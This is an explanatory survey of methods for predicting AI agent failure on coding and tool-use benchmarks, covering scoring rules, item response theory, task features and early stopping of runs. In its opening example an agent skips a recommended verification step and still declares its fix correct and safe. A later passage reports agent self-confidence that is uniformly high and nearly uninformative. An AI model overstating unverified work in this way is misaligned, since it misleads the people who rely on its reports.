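# Predicting whether an AI agent will fail a task: trained predictors and model judges

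## What a failure forecast is and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. Agents fix bugs, operate computers and handle customer requests, but they often fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites published failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. A failed run can take as much time and money as a successful one before anyone knows the outcome. A failure forecast is an estimate, made before or during the run, of the probability that the agent will fail.

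Some forecasts come from the agent's own stated confidence, and others come from a separate model. The separate model may be a predictor (trained on the outcomes of past runs), a model judge (a language model prompted, but not trained, to assess a run) or a process reward model (which scores each step instead of only the end).

### One run, from issue to tests

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of more than 21,000 programming tasks from public Python projects, includes a short example run. A user of scikit-rf, a library for radio-frequency engineering, had noticed that a plotting function checked whether x was 1 or −1 when it should have checked y. The agent, GPT-4.1 in a minimal scaffold, took eight turns. It searched the code for the function, opened the file, replaced the two faulty lines, listed three directories looking for tests,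 and ran the project's test suite. It finished with a checklist, at the end of which it declared the solution correct and safe to submit. Its instructions recommended a script to reproduce the error, but the agent skipped this step, saying that reading the code was enough.

The task is the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. The eight turns are one run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task. The trajectory is the record of the run, including the agent's messages and actions and whatever the environment returned. A prefix is the part of the trajectory available when the forecast is made, such as everything up to the edit in turn three. A prefix can be "the first five turns" but not "the first half of the run", because nobody knows how long an unfinished run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count their prefixes in turns for this reason.

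The evaluator applies the agent's patch to the code, runs the tests and compares the results with two lists, as *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both times, which are meant to catch a patch that breaks something else, according to *SWE-bench* (2023), which introduced the format. The run succeeds if every test on both lists passes, regardless of what the agent claims at the end. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that SWE-bench withholds the tests that expose the bug, so a clean result from the agent's own test run is only some evidence of success.

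### Forecasts and verdicts

People ask three different questions about failure, and each has its own moment.

A forecast of whether an agent will fail at a task is made before the run, based on the task and the agent's track record. The task itself offers plenty of evidence. In SWE-bench, the median task has a 140-word description and a codebase of just under 1,900 files. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) studies these forecasts partly because evaluating an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, costs $350 to $500 each time.

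*Is this run failing?* belongs in the middle. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give the exact target. Write the prefix at step $t$ as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$, the observations and actions so far, and let $Y = 1$ if the run ends in success. The quantity to estimate is

$$q_t = P(Y = 1 \mid h_t),$$

and the probability of failure is $1 - q_t$. In practice $q_t$ is the share of successes one would count after restarting the agent many times from the same prefix. It can go up as well as down. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a scaffold of that name, has a small example: an agent that set out to edit a file eventually managed it 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once a first attempt had failed.

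A forecast is made before a run ends, while a verdict on whether the run failed is made afterwards, using the whole trajectory. People confuse the two because they use some of the same tools for both. For example, they give partial trajectories to model judges built to grade finished runs, but how well a judge grades finished runs is weak evidence of how well it predicts the outcome of unfinished ones.

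The question about the task differs from the question about the run because agents don't always do the same thing twice. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that solved one SWE-bench task, django-10914, in nine runs out of ten. The SWE-agent team ran GPT-4 six times over the same 300 tasks. It solved 17.9% of them on average, and the total barely varied between runs, but it solved 32.7% at least once. For many tasks, then, the best possible forecast before the run is a probability well away from both 0 and 1.

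### Who decides that a run failed

Scoring a forecast requires labeling the outcome as a success or failure. In coding, tests provide the label. For an agent that books flights or cancels orders, the evaluator can check whether the final state of the environment, typically a database, holds the right entries. Where neither check exists, human experts judge the result. All three kinds of label contain errors. For example, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, because the test files may not cover everything it affects.

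Scoring also requires a rule for runs that never finish. SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist when a run reaches its $4 cost limit, so the tests can label that run like any other. Of Raghu and colleagues' 500 runs in WebShop, a simulated online store, 163 reached an outcome, 145 hit the step limit, and 192 broke off because the software could not parse the agent's output. One could count the 337 unfinished runs as failures or leave them out. Leaving them out probably removes many of the hardest tasks, because the runs that hit the step limit averaged 30.0 steps, against 9.9 for the completed ones.

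A failure label alone also doesn't show how much failures differ. The SWE-agent team sorted 15 failed runs by cause and had GPT-4o sort all 248, and GPT-4o agreed with the team on 87% of those 15. Of the failures, 52.0% were fixes that were wrong or too narrow, and 23.4% were runs stuck in a loop of botched edits. A loop is visible in the prefix, but a wrong fix can look like good work until the tests run.

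### The early assessors

Research on forecasting another model's errors predates the current interest in agents. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) trained an "assessor", a small predictor that estimates from the input alone whether a large language model will answer correctly. Their assessor was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. It covered four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models on data-cleaning problems such as rewriting a date in another format. Its inputs were yes-or-no features of the text, such as whether it contained digits or an @ sign, and facts about the model, such as its parameter count. One forecast took about 1,450 comparisons, far less computation than a pass through a 175-billion-parameter model. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) extended assessors to newly released models and found that their predictive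 power fell significantly on data unlike the training data. *PredictaBoard* (2025) introduced a benchmark for building assessors. Zhou and colleagues queried their models with randomness turned off, so each input had one answer and one label. An agent, however, can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. Evidence about the outcome also accumulates while the agent works, and stopping a run partway saves the remaining computation.

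### Ranking runs

Failure forecasts are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With failure as the positive class, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose a predictor gives three failed runs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successful runs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of one failed and one successful run, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so a predictor that gives every run the same score gets 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

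Many researchers, including Ge and colleagues, forecast success rather than failure. This doesn't change AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves correctly ranked pairs correctly ranked. The source of the runs matters more. AUROC over many tasks together (pooled AUROC) can be far higher than AUROC over repeated runs of one task by one agent (within-task AUROC). AUROC also depends on how much of each run the predictor was given. Automata, a predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt, has a published AUROC of 0.799 on SWE-agent runs, but it was given complete trajectories, so the figure measures verdicts rather than forecasts.

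### Getting the probabilities right

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the predictor above halved all its scores, its AUROC would still be 0.89, but its forecasts would average 24% in a set where half the runs failed. A rule that stopped runs with a predicted failure probability above 50% would then stop none of them.

A predictor is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance of failure should fail. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with failure as 1 and success as 0, so lower is better.

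| Forecasts | Failed runs | Successful runs | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.152 |
| Halved | 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.255 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The halved forecasts have a slightly worse Brier score than a forecast made with no information. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between runs, so calibration alone is a poor goal.

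The Brier score rewards honesty in a precise sense. If a run fails with true probability $q$ and the predictor outputs $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The second term comes from chance in the outcome. If a run is equally likely to fail or succeed, this term is 0.25, and no forecaster can get an expected score below that.

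Raghu and colleagues show how much ranking scores and probability scores can differ in practice. They took the confidence that an agent running on Gemma 4 31B expressed at each step of 201 runs on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of tool use in customer service. Nearly all the values were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They then recalibrated them with a fitted curve that maps stated confidence to observed success. AUROC changed by only 0.010, but the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, improved by 5.67 nats (natural-log units). Before the correction, the agent's confidence scored far worse than a constant forecast at the average success rate. Afterwards it scored only 0.008 nats better, so the original confidence had contained almost no information. The log score has no lower bound and heavily penalizes a confidence of 1.00 on a failed run, which probably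 explains some of the size of the improvement, but not its direction.

### Raising an alarm

Acting on a forecast requires a threshold for flagging runs. Precision is the share of flagged runs that fail, and recall is the share of failures that get flagged. Zhou and colleagues tried a strict threshold on the GPT-3 models, rejecting an input when the assessor's predicted chance of a correct answer was below 1%. This rejected 5,340 inputs, of which 5,114 would have produced errors, for a precision of 96%. Another 6,004 errors got through, so recall was 46%.

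The assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135, and Zhou and colleagues call it well calibrated. It gave each rejected input less than a 1% chance of a correct answer, yet 226 of them, or 4.2%, would have been answered correctly. A predictor can be decent on average and still be overconfident at the extreme, where a strict threshold operates.

All of these numbers also depend on the base rate, the share of runs that fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed a set of 80,036 SWE-agent runs, of which 83.3% failed. A rule that always predicts failure would be 83.3% accurate on that set, with perfect recall but an AUROC of 0.5. Brier scores can also mislead when base rates differ, because it is easy to score well on a model that nearly always fails. The assessor of Zhou and colleagues had a better Brier score for a tiny Google model that got 5.4% of its answers right than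 for the largest GPT-3 (0.022 against 0.125, where lower is better), but a worse AUROC (0.636 against 0.917).

Precision falls most when failures become rare. A predictor that flags 80% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones has 95% precision when 83.3% of runs fail. If the agent fails only 10% of runs, precision drops to 31% with the same AUROC, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would interrupt runs that were going to succeed.

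## Predicting failure from the task description

Before a run starts, a forecaster has two kinds of evidence: the agent's past results and the task itself. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that the makers of exams such as the SAT use, combines them. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of success is the logistic function of the difference:

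$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving a task of difficulty 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The forecasts depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. A difficulty of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point.

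Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from a grid of past results, with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and many empty cells. They choose the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Because they estimate abilities and difficulties together, an agent that attempted only hard tasks doesn't get a low ability estimate just because its success rate is low.

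The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent, so it cannot represent a task that is easy for one agent and hard for another equally able one. This strong assumption seems tolerable. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the model to the results of 497 agents on 17 benchmarks, and it separated successes from failures in those same results with an AUROC of 0.937.

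### Turning a task into a difficulty

The Rasch model has no difficulty value for a task that no agent has attempted, so Ge and colleagues estimate difficulty from the task's contents. They use four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro (harder tasks from a wider range of projects), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GSO (speeding up code, where success means at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version).

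The method first fits abilities and difficulties to published results, then holds the difficulties fixed. Next, it converts each task into a list of numbers, called features, in two ways.

One way to predict failure from the task description is to use a text embedding. An open-weight language model receives the task, its reference solution and a question about how difficult the task is, and the model's internal activations at the last token serve as the embedding. This method ignores the model's answer to the question, so it differs from asking a language model directly for a probability of success.

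The other way is to have models rate the task using a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 rates qualities such as how much specialized knowledge the task needs, how hard it is to check a solution, and how complex the code change is (from a one-line edit to a redesign). GPT-5.4 explores the codebase with a few commands and rates its size and how spread out the fix is likely to be. The standard set has 15 ratings.

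A ridge regression then learns to predict difficulty from the features. For a task with feature vector $f_j$, the prediction is $w^\top f_j + b$, with the weights chosen to minimize

$$\sum_j (\beta_j - w^\top f_j - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error on tasks with known difficulties. The second penalizes large weights. An embedding contains thousands of numbers and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so without the penalty the regression could fit the training tasks perfectly but predict new ones poorly. For a new task, Ge and colleagues compute the features, predict the difficulty, and put the predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into the logistic function.

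The method also treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated ability of 3.33 and the mini-SWE-agent scaffold −0.46, for a total of 2.87. The average task difficulty, leaving out tasks that no agent solved, is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified and 2.91 on GSO. This agent's predicted chance of solving a task of average difficulty is therefore 98% on SWE-bench Verified and 49% on GSO.

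The split allows forecasts for new combinations of familiar language models and scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930, against 0.852 for a baseline that used only each task's average solve rate. The language model appears to matter more than the scaffold. Estimated ability ranges from −5.0 (GPT-3.5) to 3.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) for language models and from −3.0 to 1.5 for scaffolds, although the estimates are unreliable for the 46 of 72 scaffolds that appeared only once. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, where agents with the same language model agreed on far more tasks than agents with the same scaffold.

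A new language model has no ability estimate until it has been run on a few tasks. For new combinations of known parts, Ge and colleagues found that adding the two parts' abilities was about as accurate as running the agent on ten random tasks. After around 40 tasks, starting from that sum no longer helped.

### What the headline scores measure

Ge and colleagues hid a random fifth of each benchmark's tasks, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every task had been in the hidden group. These are the AUROCs on hidden tasks:

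| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Rubric ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle: difficulty fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The features beat the baseline on all four benchmarks, but the baseline is surprisingly good for a method that gives an agent the same forecast on every task.

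A predictor that scores every run by the agent's overall success rate has no information about which tasks are hard, but it can still score well when the test data mix strong and weak agents. Suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak one solves two. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The predictor ranks 64 pairs correctly, because the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed. It ranks 4 pairs incorrectly, because the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed. The other 32 pairs are ties, because both runs belong to the same agent. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80.

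Krsteski and Meyer make this criticism formally. With a predicted difficulty $\hat\beta$ for each task, AUROC is the probability that

$$\theta_a - \theta_{a'} > \hat\beta_t - \hat\beta_{t'},$$

where agent $a$ succeeded on task $t$ and agent $a'$ failed on task $t'$. If every task gets the same difficulty, the right-hand side is zero and only the agents' abilities count. On their data this constant forecast had an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806, still without distinguishing between any two tasks in the same benchmark.

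Differences between agents don't help someone predict which tasks a single agent will fail, so the baseline's AUROC would be 0.5 in that case. The improvement over the baseline, such as from 0.718 to 0.841, shows how much the task features help, not the 0.841 itself.

The oracle uses the outcomes it predicts, so its score is a ceiling that no real forecast could reach. In another experiment, Ge and colleagues hid individual results but kept other agents' results on the same tasks. Ordinary IRT then had an AUROC of 0.875 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.814 on GSO. On GSO, the combined features (0.787) predicted almost as well as a record of which other agents had solved the task.

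### What is known before the work is done

The best of these predictors use the reference solution and the tests. Ge and colleagues built their method mainly for benchmark designers, who have both before any agent starts. A person delegating new work has no reference solution, because that is what they want the agent to produce, and often has no tests either.

This affects more of the features than it first appears. In the main experiment, Claude saw the solution and tests even when it rated the issue text, for instance when it judged how much debugging the problem would need. To measure the effect of each source, Ge and colleagues removed the hidden material from the prompt and collected the ratings again. They then added the sources back one at a time:

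| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Task statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + codebase or environment | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The first three rows use only information that a person delegating work could have. On SWE-bench Verified, the issue text and codebase provide about three-fifths of the total improvement over the baseline. Most of the rest comes from the tests, perhaps because they often check for behaviour that isn't described in the issue.

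On GSO, the task statement and codebase don't improve the forecasts, which score 0.713 with them and 0.718 without. It is probably hard to tell how difficult an optimization will be until someone has found it. On Terminal-Bench, the task statement is nearly enough by itself, though this may be partly because the prompt included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard.

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) report a higher figure, 0.863, without using a language model to make the forecast. They took 45,769 programming tasks that one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. They computed 54 features with fixed rules and trained XGBoost, a method that sums the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict whether at least one attempt would succeed. Because the data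 covers only one agent, differences between agents can't inflate the score.

They describe their method as a way of estimating difficulty in advance, but 13 of the 54 features come from the finished patch. These include how many lines it deletes, how many separate blocks it edits and how far apart the blocks are. Another 14 describe the repository, such as its number of files and folders, and 27 describe the wording of the issue. Al-Haque and Johnson also trained on each group separately:

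| Features | Available before the work? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Issue wording | Yes | 0.599 |
| Repository | Yes | 0.839 |
| Repository and wording | Yes | 0.839 |
| Finished patch | No | 0.846 |
| All 54 | Partly | 0.863 |

Removing the patch lowers the score by only 0.024, but the repository score is suspiciously high. The tasks come from just 1,553 repositories, about 29 tasks each, and Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so most repositories probably appear in both the training and the test set. The exact file and folder counts together are almost enough to identify a repository. XGBoost can use them to learn that the agent usually fails in a particular repository, without learning what makes repositories difficult. The data also combine two task collections, and the repository features may reveal which one a task came from. A split that kept each repository entirely in training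 or entirely in testing would show how much of the 0.839 carries over to unfamiliar repositories.

A company that uses an agent on the same few codebases every day could legitimately and easily predict failure from its own past results in each codebase. For a new codebase, 0.839 is probably too high.

The low score for wording is compatible with Ge and colleagues' finding that the issue text is useful. Al-Haque and Johnson's wording features count things such as pronouns per sentence and the depth of nested clauses, while Claude rated what the issue was about. The two AUROCs also have different baselines, 0.5 with one agent and 0.718 with many. Wording mattered somewhat more for tasks of medium difficulty. A wording feature was among the five largest influences on the forecast for 70.3% of tasks near the average prediction, but for only 6.8% of the hardest tenth.

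A task also counts as a success here if any one of several attempts succeeds, which is an easier standard than in an ordinary forecast. When Al-Haque and Johnson instead predicted the share of attempts that succeeded, the features explained 41% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is due to chance, since 17.7% of the tasks had both successful and failed runs.

### Forecasting an unfamiliar kind of task

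All the results so far come from predictors trained and tested on tasks from the same benchmark or collection. Ge and colleagues also trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. Their best AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.787 to 0.743 on GSO. The baselines, which now used the language model's success rate on the other benchmarks, scored 0.571 and 0.637.

These predictors still had access to reference solutions and tests, so they would probably do worse for someone delegating an unfamiliar kind of work. Rubric ratings transferred better than embeddings, and adding embeddings to the ratings made the forecasts worse. This makes sense if an embedding mostly encodes a task's topic, since a topic associated with failure in one benchmark may not be associated with it in another.

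Krsteski and Meyer tested a much wider range of work, including web browsing, cybersecurity, mathematics and office tasks, using only information from before the run. Instead of AUROC, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the predicted order of tasks within each benchmark with the order of their fitted difficulties. This comparison ignores differences between agents. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

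Some of their features measure a language model's uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes out some reasoning about the task, and a small open-weight model then reads it. At each position the small model assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every possible next token $v$, and the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

is high when many continuations seem plausible. The features include the average entropy, its spread and how it changes through the text. The idea is that reasoning about a hard task is less predictable.

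| Features | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single kind of feature, and embeddings were useless on an unseen benchmark. Even with the full set of features, the best of several regression methods picked the harder of two tasks from an unseen benchmark only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied so widely between benchmarks that the forecasts must have been worthless on some of them.

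Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing their features takes 25 times fewer tokens than measuring difficulty directly with ten runs per task. By their figures, the features for one task take about 40,000 tokens and one run takes 100,000, so for someone who would run the task only once, the features take only about 2.5 times fewer tokens. However, small, cheap models probably process most of the 40,000.

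In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) extended the data to 30 benchmarks, including new legal and clinical ones, and predicted the difficulty of 9,299 tasks from embeddings. When they ranked all the tasks together, predictions from the instruction text achieved a correlation of 0.484, compared with 0.465 from using each benchmark's average difficulty, so most of the text's predictive value came from identifying the kind of task.

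Within benchmarks, predictions from the instruction text alone had a correlation of 0.263. Adding descriptions of the environment and the available actions, along with the correct answer, raised this only to 0.298. The correct answer seems to help much less here than the reference solution did on GSO, perhaps because it is hard to infer from a final answer how much work is needed to reach it. Krsteski and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same benchmarks, so the 0.263 doesn't show how well the predictions would hold up on new kinds of work.

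### Which tasks fail

In coding, the clearest sign of a difficult task is a fix that is spread out. Al-Haque and Johnson ranked their 54 features using SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The top three were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the distance between edits, and higher values of each made the predictor more likely to forecast failure. The number of top-level folders in the repository ranked fourth. The task with the highest predicted chance of success, 99.7%, needed two compact edits in pygments, a library for colouring source code. The task with the lowest, 1.3%, needed a patch of only moderate size, but in a repository with many top-level folders.

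*RepoRescue* (2026), a study of agents that repair compatibility problems across whole repositories, found that repository size explained only part of the difficulty. Whether a patch had to keep its assumptions consistent across several files distinguished hard tasks from easy ones more clearly.

Agents also fail some tasks that need only a very small fix. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of their 19 agents solved, although each fix changes at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour. In one of them, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and keeps the original value separately. Saving the figure stores the doubled value, so every save and reload doubles it again. The fix is three lines long, but finding it requires understanding how two distant parts of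 the library interact.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 tasks with 25 equally small ones that every agent solved. Of 90 features, five differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as one would expect by chance. The strongest difference is probably real. The fix had to make an average of 2.42 failing tests pass in the unsolved tasks, compared with 1.24 in the solved ones. A person delegating new work usually can't see this number either.

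A task can also be hard because its description or tests are faulty. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor gave the same, roughly average, difficulty to two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had audited. Agents solved django-14725 in only 9% of attempts, and the audit had found that its description left out necessary information. They solved django-11451 in 71.8% of attempts, and the audit had discussed it as a case where models may have seen the solution in training. Two examples are weak evidence, but they illustrate how agents can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to how demanding the work looks.

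Tasks outside coding have no patch whose edits can be counted. The closest equivalent may be the number of places that have to stay consistent with each other, such as the clauses of a contract. Rubric questions about specialized knowledge or the difficulty of checking the result apply to almost any task, but Ge and colleagues tested theirs only on software and command-line work. The time a skilled person would need can also be measured outside coding. On 1,676 tasks with recorded human times, Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of 0.42 between the actual times and times predicted from the fitted difficulties. That is high enough to help decide which tasks to review, but it leaves many exceptions like the 12 small fixes.

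The scoring rule may matter even more in professional work. HarveyAI-Lab, a legal benchmark in Krsteski and colleagues' corpus, has about 60 checks per task, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them. Agents passed 29.3% of the checks on average but succeeded in 0.17% of runs. A law firm choosing which tasks to delegate would learn more from a forecast of the share of checks a run will pass than from a forecast of failure.

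## Predicting failure from a run in progress

Once an agent starts work, its actions and their results provide evidence that a task description can't. Most predictors that use this evidence are built the same way. Researchers collect finished runs with known outcomes, cut each run into prefixes, and label every prefix with the run's final outcome. They then train a classifier on the labelled prefixes and, ideally, test it on tasks not in the training data.

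A classifier can learn to estimate the probability of failure from prefixes labeled with the final outcome of their run. If an agent ruins a 40-step run with a bad edit at step 30, even the prefix that ends at step 10 gets the label "failure", although nothing had gone wrong yet. Similar prefixes from successful runs get the label "success", so with enough of both, the classifier learns what share of runs fail after a start like this. It needs many runs, because the 40 prefixes of one run share a single outcome and so aren't 40 independent examples.

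If the same tasks appear in training and testing, a classifier can recognize a task and base its prediction on how often agents failed it in training, without learning to tell successful runs from failed ones. Holding out whole tasks prevents this, but researchers often hold out an agent or a random sample of runs instead.

### Stopping benchmark runs early

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the recipe to make benchmarks cheaper. In one example, an agent fixed a faulty path function with a one-line edit at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it. Someone who knew the right fix could have stopped the run there, recorded a success and saved about half the cost.

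They collected more than 21,000 runs from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, a benchmark of complex tool use. EarlyEval turns each prefix into as many as 517 numbers:

- 115 describe the agent's behaviour, such as how many edits and tests it has made, how long ago it last edited a file, which errors it has met, and whether it is repeating itself.
- 320 are a compressed record of the words in the task, the agent's actions and the output it received.
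- 82 come from the reference solution. They describe the correct patch and measure how far the files, functions and tests that the agent has touched overlap with it. Shi and colleagues used these only on SWE-bench Verified.

Two classifiers then take these numbers as input, one to estimate the probability of success and the other the probability of failure. Both use LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. Long runs have more prefixes than short ones, so EarlyEval weights each prefix by $1/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the run, so that every run counts equally in training. A fitted curve then recalibrates the scores. EarlyEval stops the run as soon as either probability reaches a threshold and records the predicted outcome as the result. If neither does, the run continues to its end.

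One classifier with an upper and a lower threshold would probably do the same job as Shi and colleagues' two classifiers. They argue that separate classifiers let evidence for success and failure build up independently. But both classifiers learn from the same features with the same settings and exactly opposite labels, so their probabilities should add up to about 1.

These are the results at the thresholds they recommend:

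| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped | Steps saved | Failure calls correct | Success calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 34.8% | 26.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, new language model | 0.90 | 20.9% | 25.4% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 17.4% | 17.7% | 91.8% | 69.0% |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 27.6% | 23.0% | 96.6% | No calls |

Predictions of success were unreliable or absent outside SWE-bench Verified, so Shi and colleagues used only predictions of failure when they ranked agents on the other two benchmarks. With this setup, EarlyEval removes 13% to 26% of steps and correctly predicts the outcome of 89% to 97% of the runs it stops. It cuts input tokens by a larger share, up to 44.1%, because the agent rereads a longer history at each later step. An agent's measured success rate changes by one or two percentage points on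 average.

EarlyEval's accuracy figure covers only the runs it stopped. On SWE-bench Verified, it made no prediction for about 65% of runs, which were presumably the hard ones to predict. Predictions of success have little value outside benchmarking, because a person delegating work needs the finished product. When EarlyEval stopped runs only for predicted failure, it saved 15.4% of steps on SWE-bench Verified, and about 3% of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

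The thresholds are also unreliable on unfamiliar scaffolds. A call at 85% confidence should be right at least 85% of the time, but on these scaffolds the success calls were right only 69% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the scaffold sets the rhythm of a run, including the order of actions and feedback, and many of the behavioural features measure that rhythm.

EarlyEval works almost as well without the reference solution. When Shi and colleagues removed the features based on that solution and retrained, the share of steps saved on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 26.0% to 24.7%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.9%. Without the behavioural features, the saving dropped to 16.4%. These results are encouraging for forecasting on tasks with no known answer.

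However, the saving could be much smaller on new tasks, which have no record of other agents' attempts. Shi and colleagues tested each agent with classifiers trained on the other agents' runs, apparently on the same tasks, so the classifiers could have relied on recognizing the task. Dropping the task description from the features made almost no difference, but the agent's commands and their output still contain file names that could identify the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues re-tested both EarlyEval and the automata described below on repeated runs of single tasks, where recognizing the task doesn't help.

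A language model can also serve as the classifier. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to read the trajectory directly. It stopped 18.7% of runs and was correct on 90.7% of those. FailFast and Vasudev and colleagues' critic are also small fine-tuned monitors. These models take more compute to run than decision trees, which score a prefix in under a millisecond on one processor core.

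### Turning runs into an automaton

A much simpler summary of a run keeps only the kind of action at each step. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces every message in a trajectory with a symbol such as "search", "edit" or "execute". For SWE-agent runs, it groups 175 commands into a few categories, and adding the type of message gives 24 symbols.

They then build a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The construction has three steps:

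1. Put all the sequences into a tree, in which runs share a branch until they first differ.
2. Merge all points in the tree that the agent reached by the same kind of action. In the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, the two "search" points become one state, and the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop.
3. Delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

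The machine has one state for each symbol plus a starting state, so SWE-agent's has 25. It is essentially a map of which action directly follows which. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of each transition from its count $C(q,a)$, the number of times action $a$ followed state $q$:

$$\hat P(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + |\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of symbols. Suppose the data contain 100 moves out of the "edit" state, 70 of them to "execute". With 24 symbols, the estimated probability of that move is 71/124, or 57%. A move that never occurred gets 1/124. The surprise of a move is $-\log_2 \hat P$, which is 0.8 bits for the common move and 7.0 bits for the unseen one.

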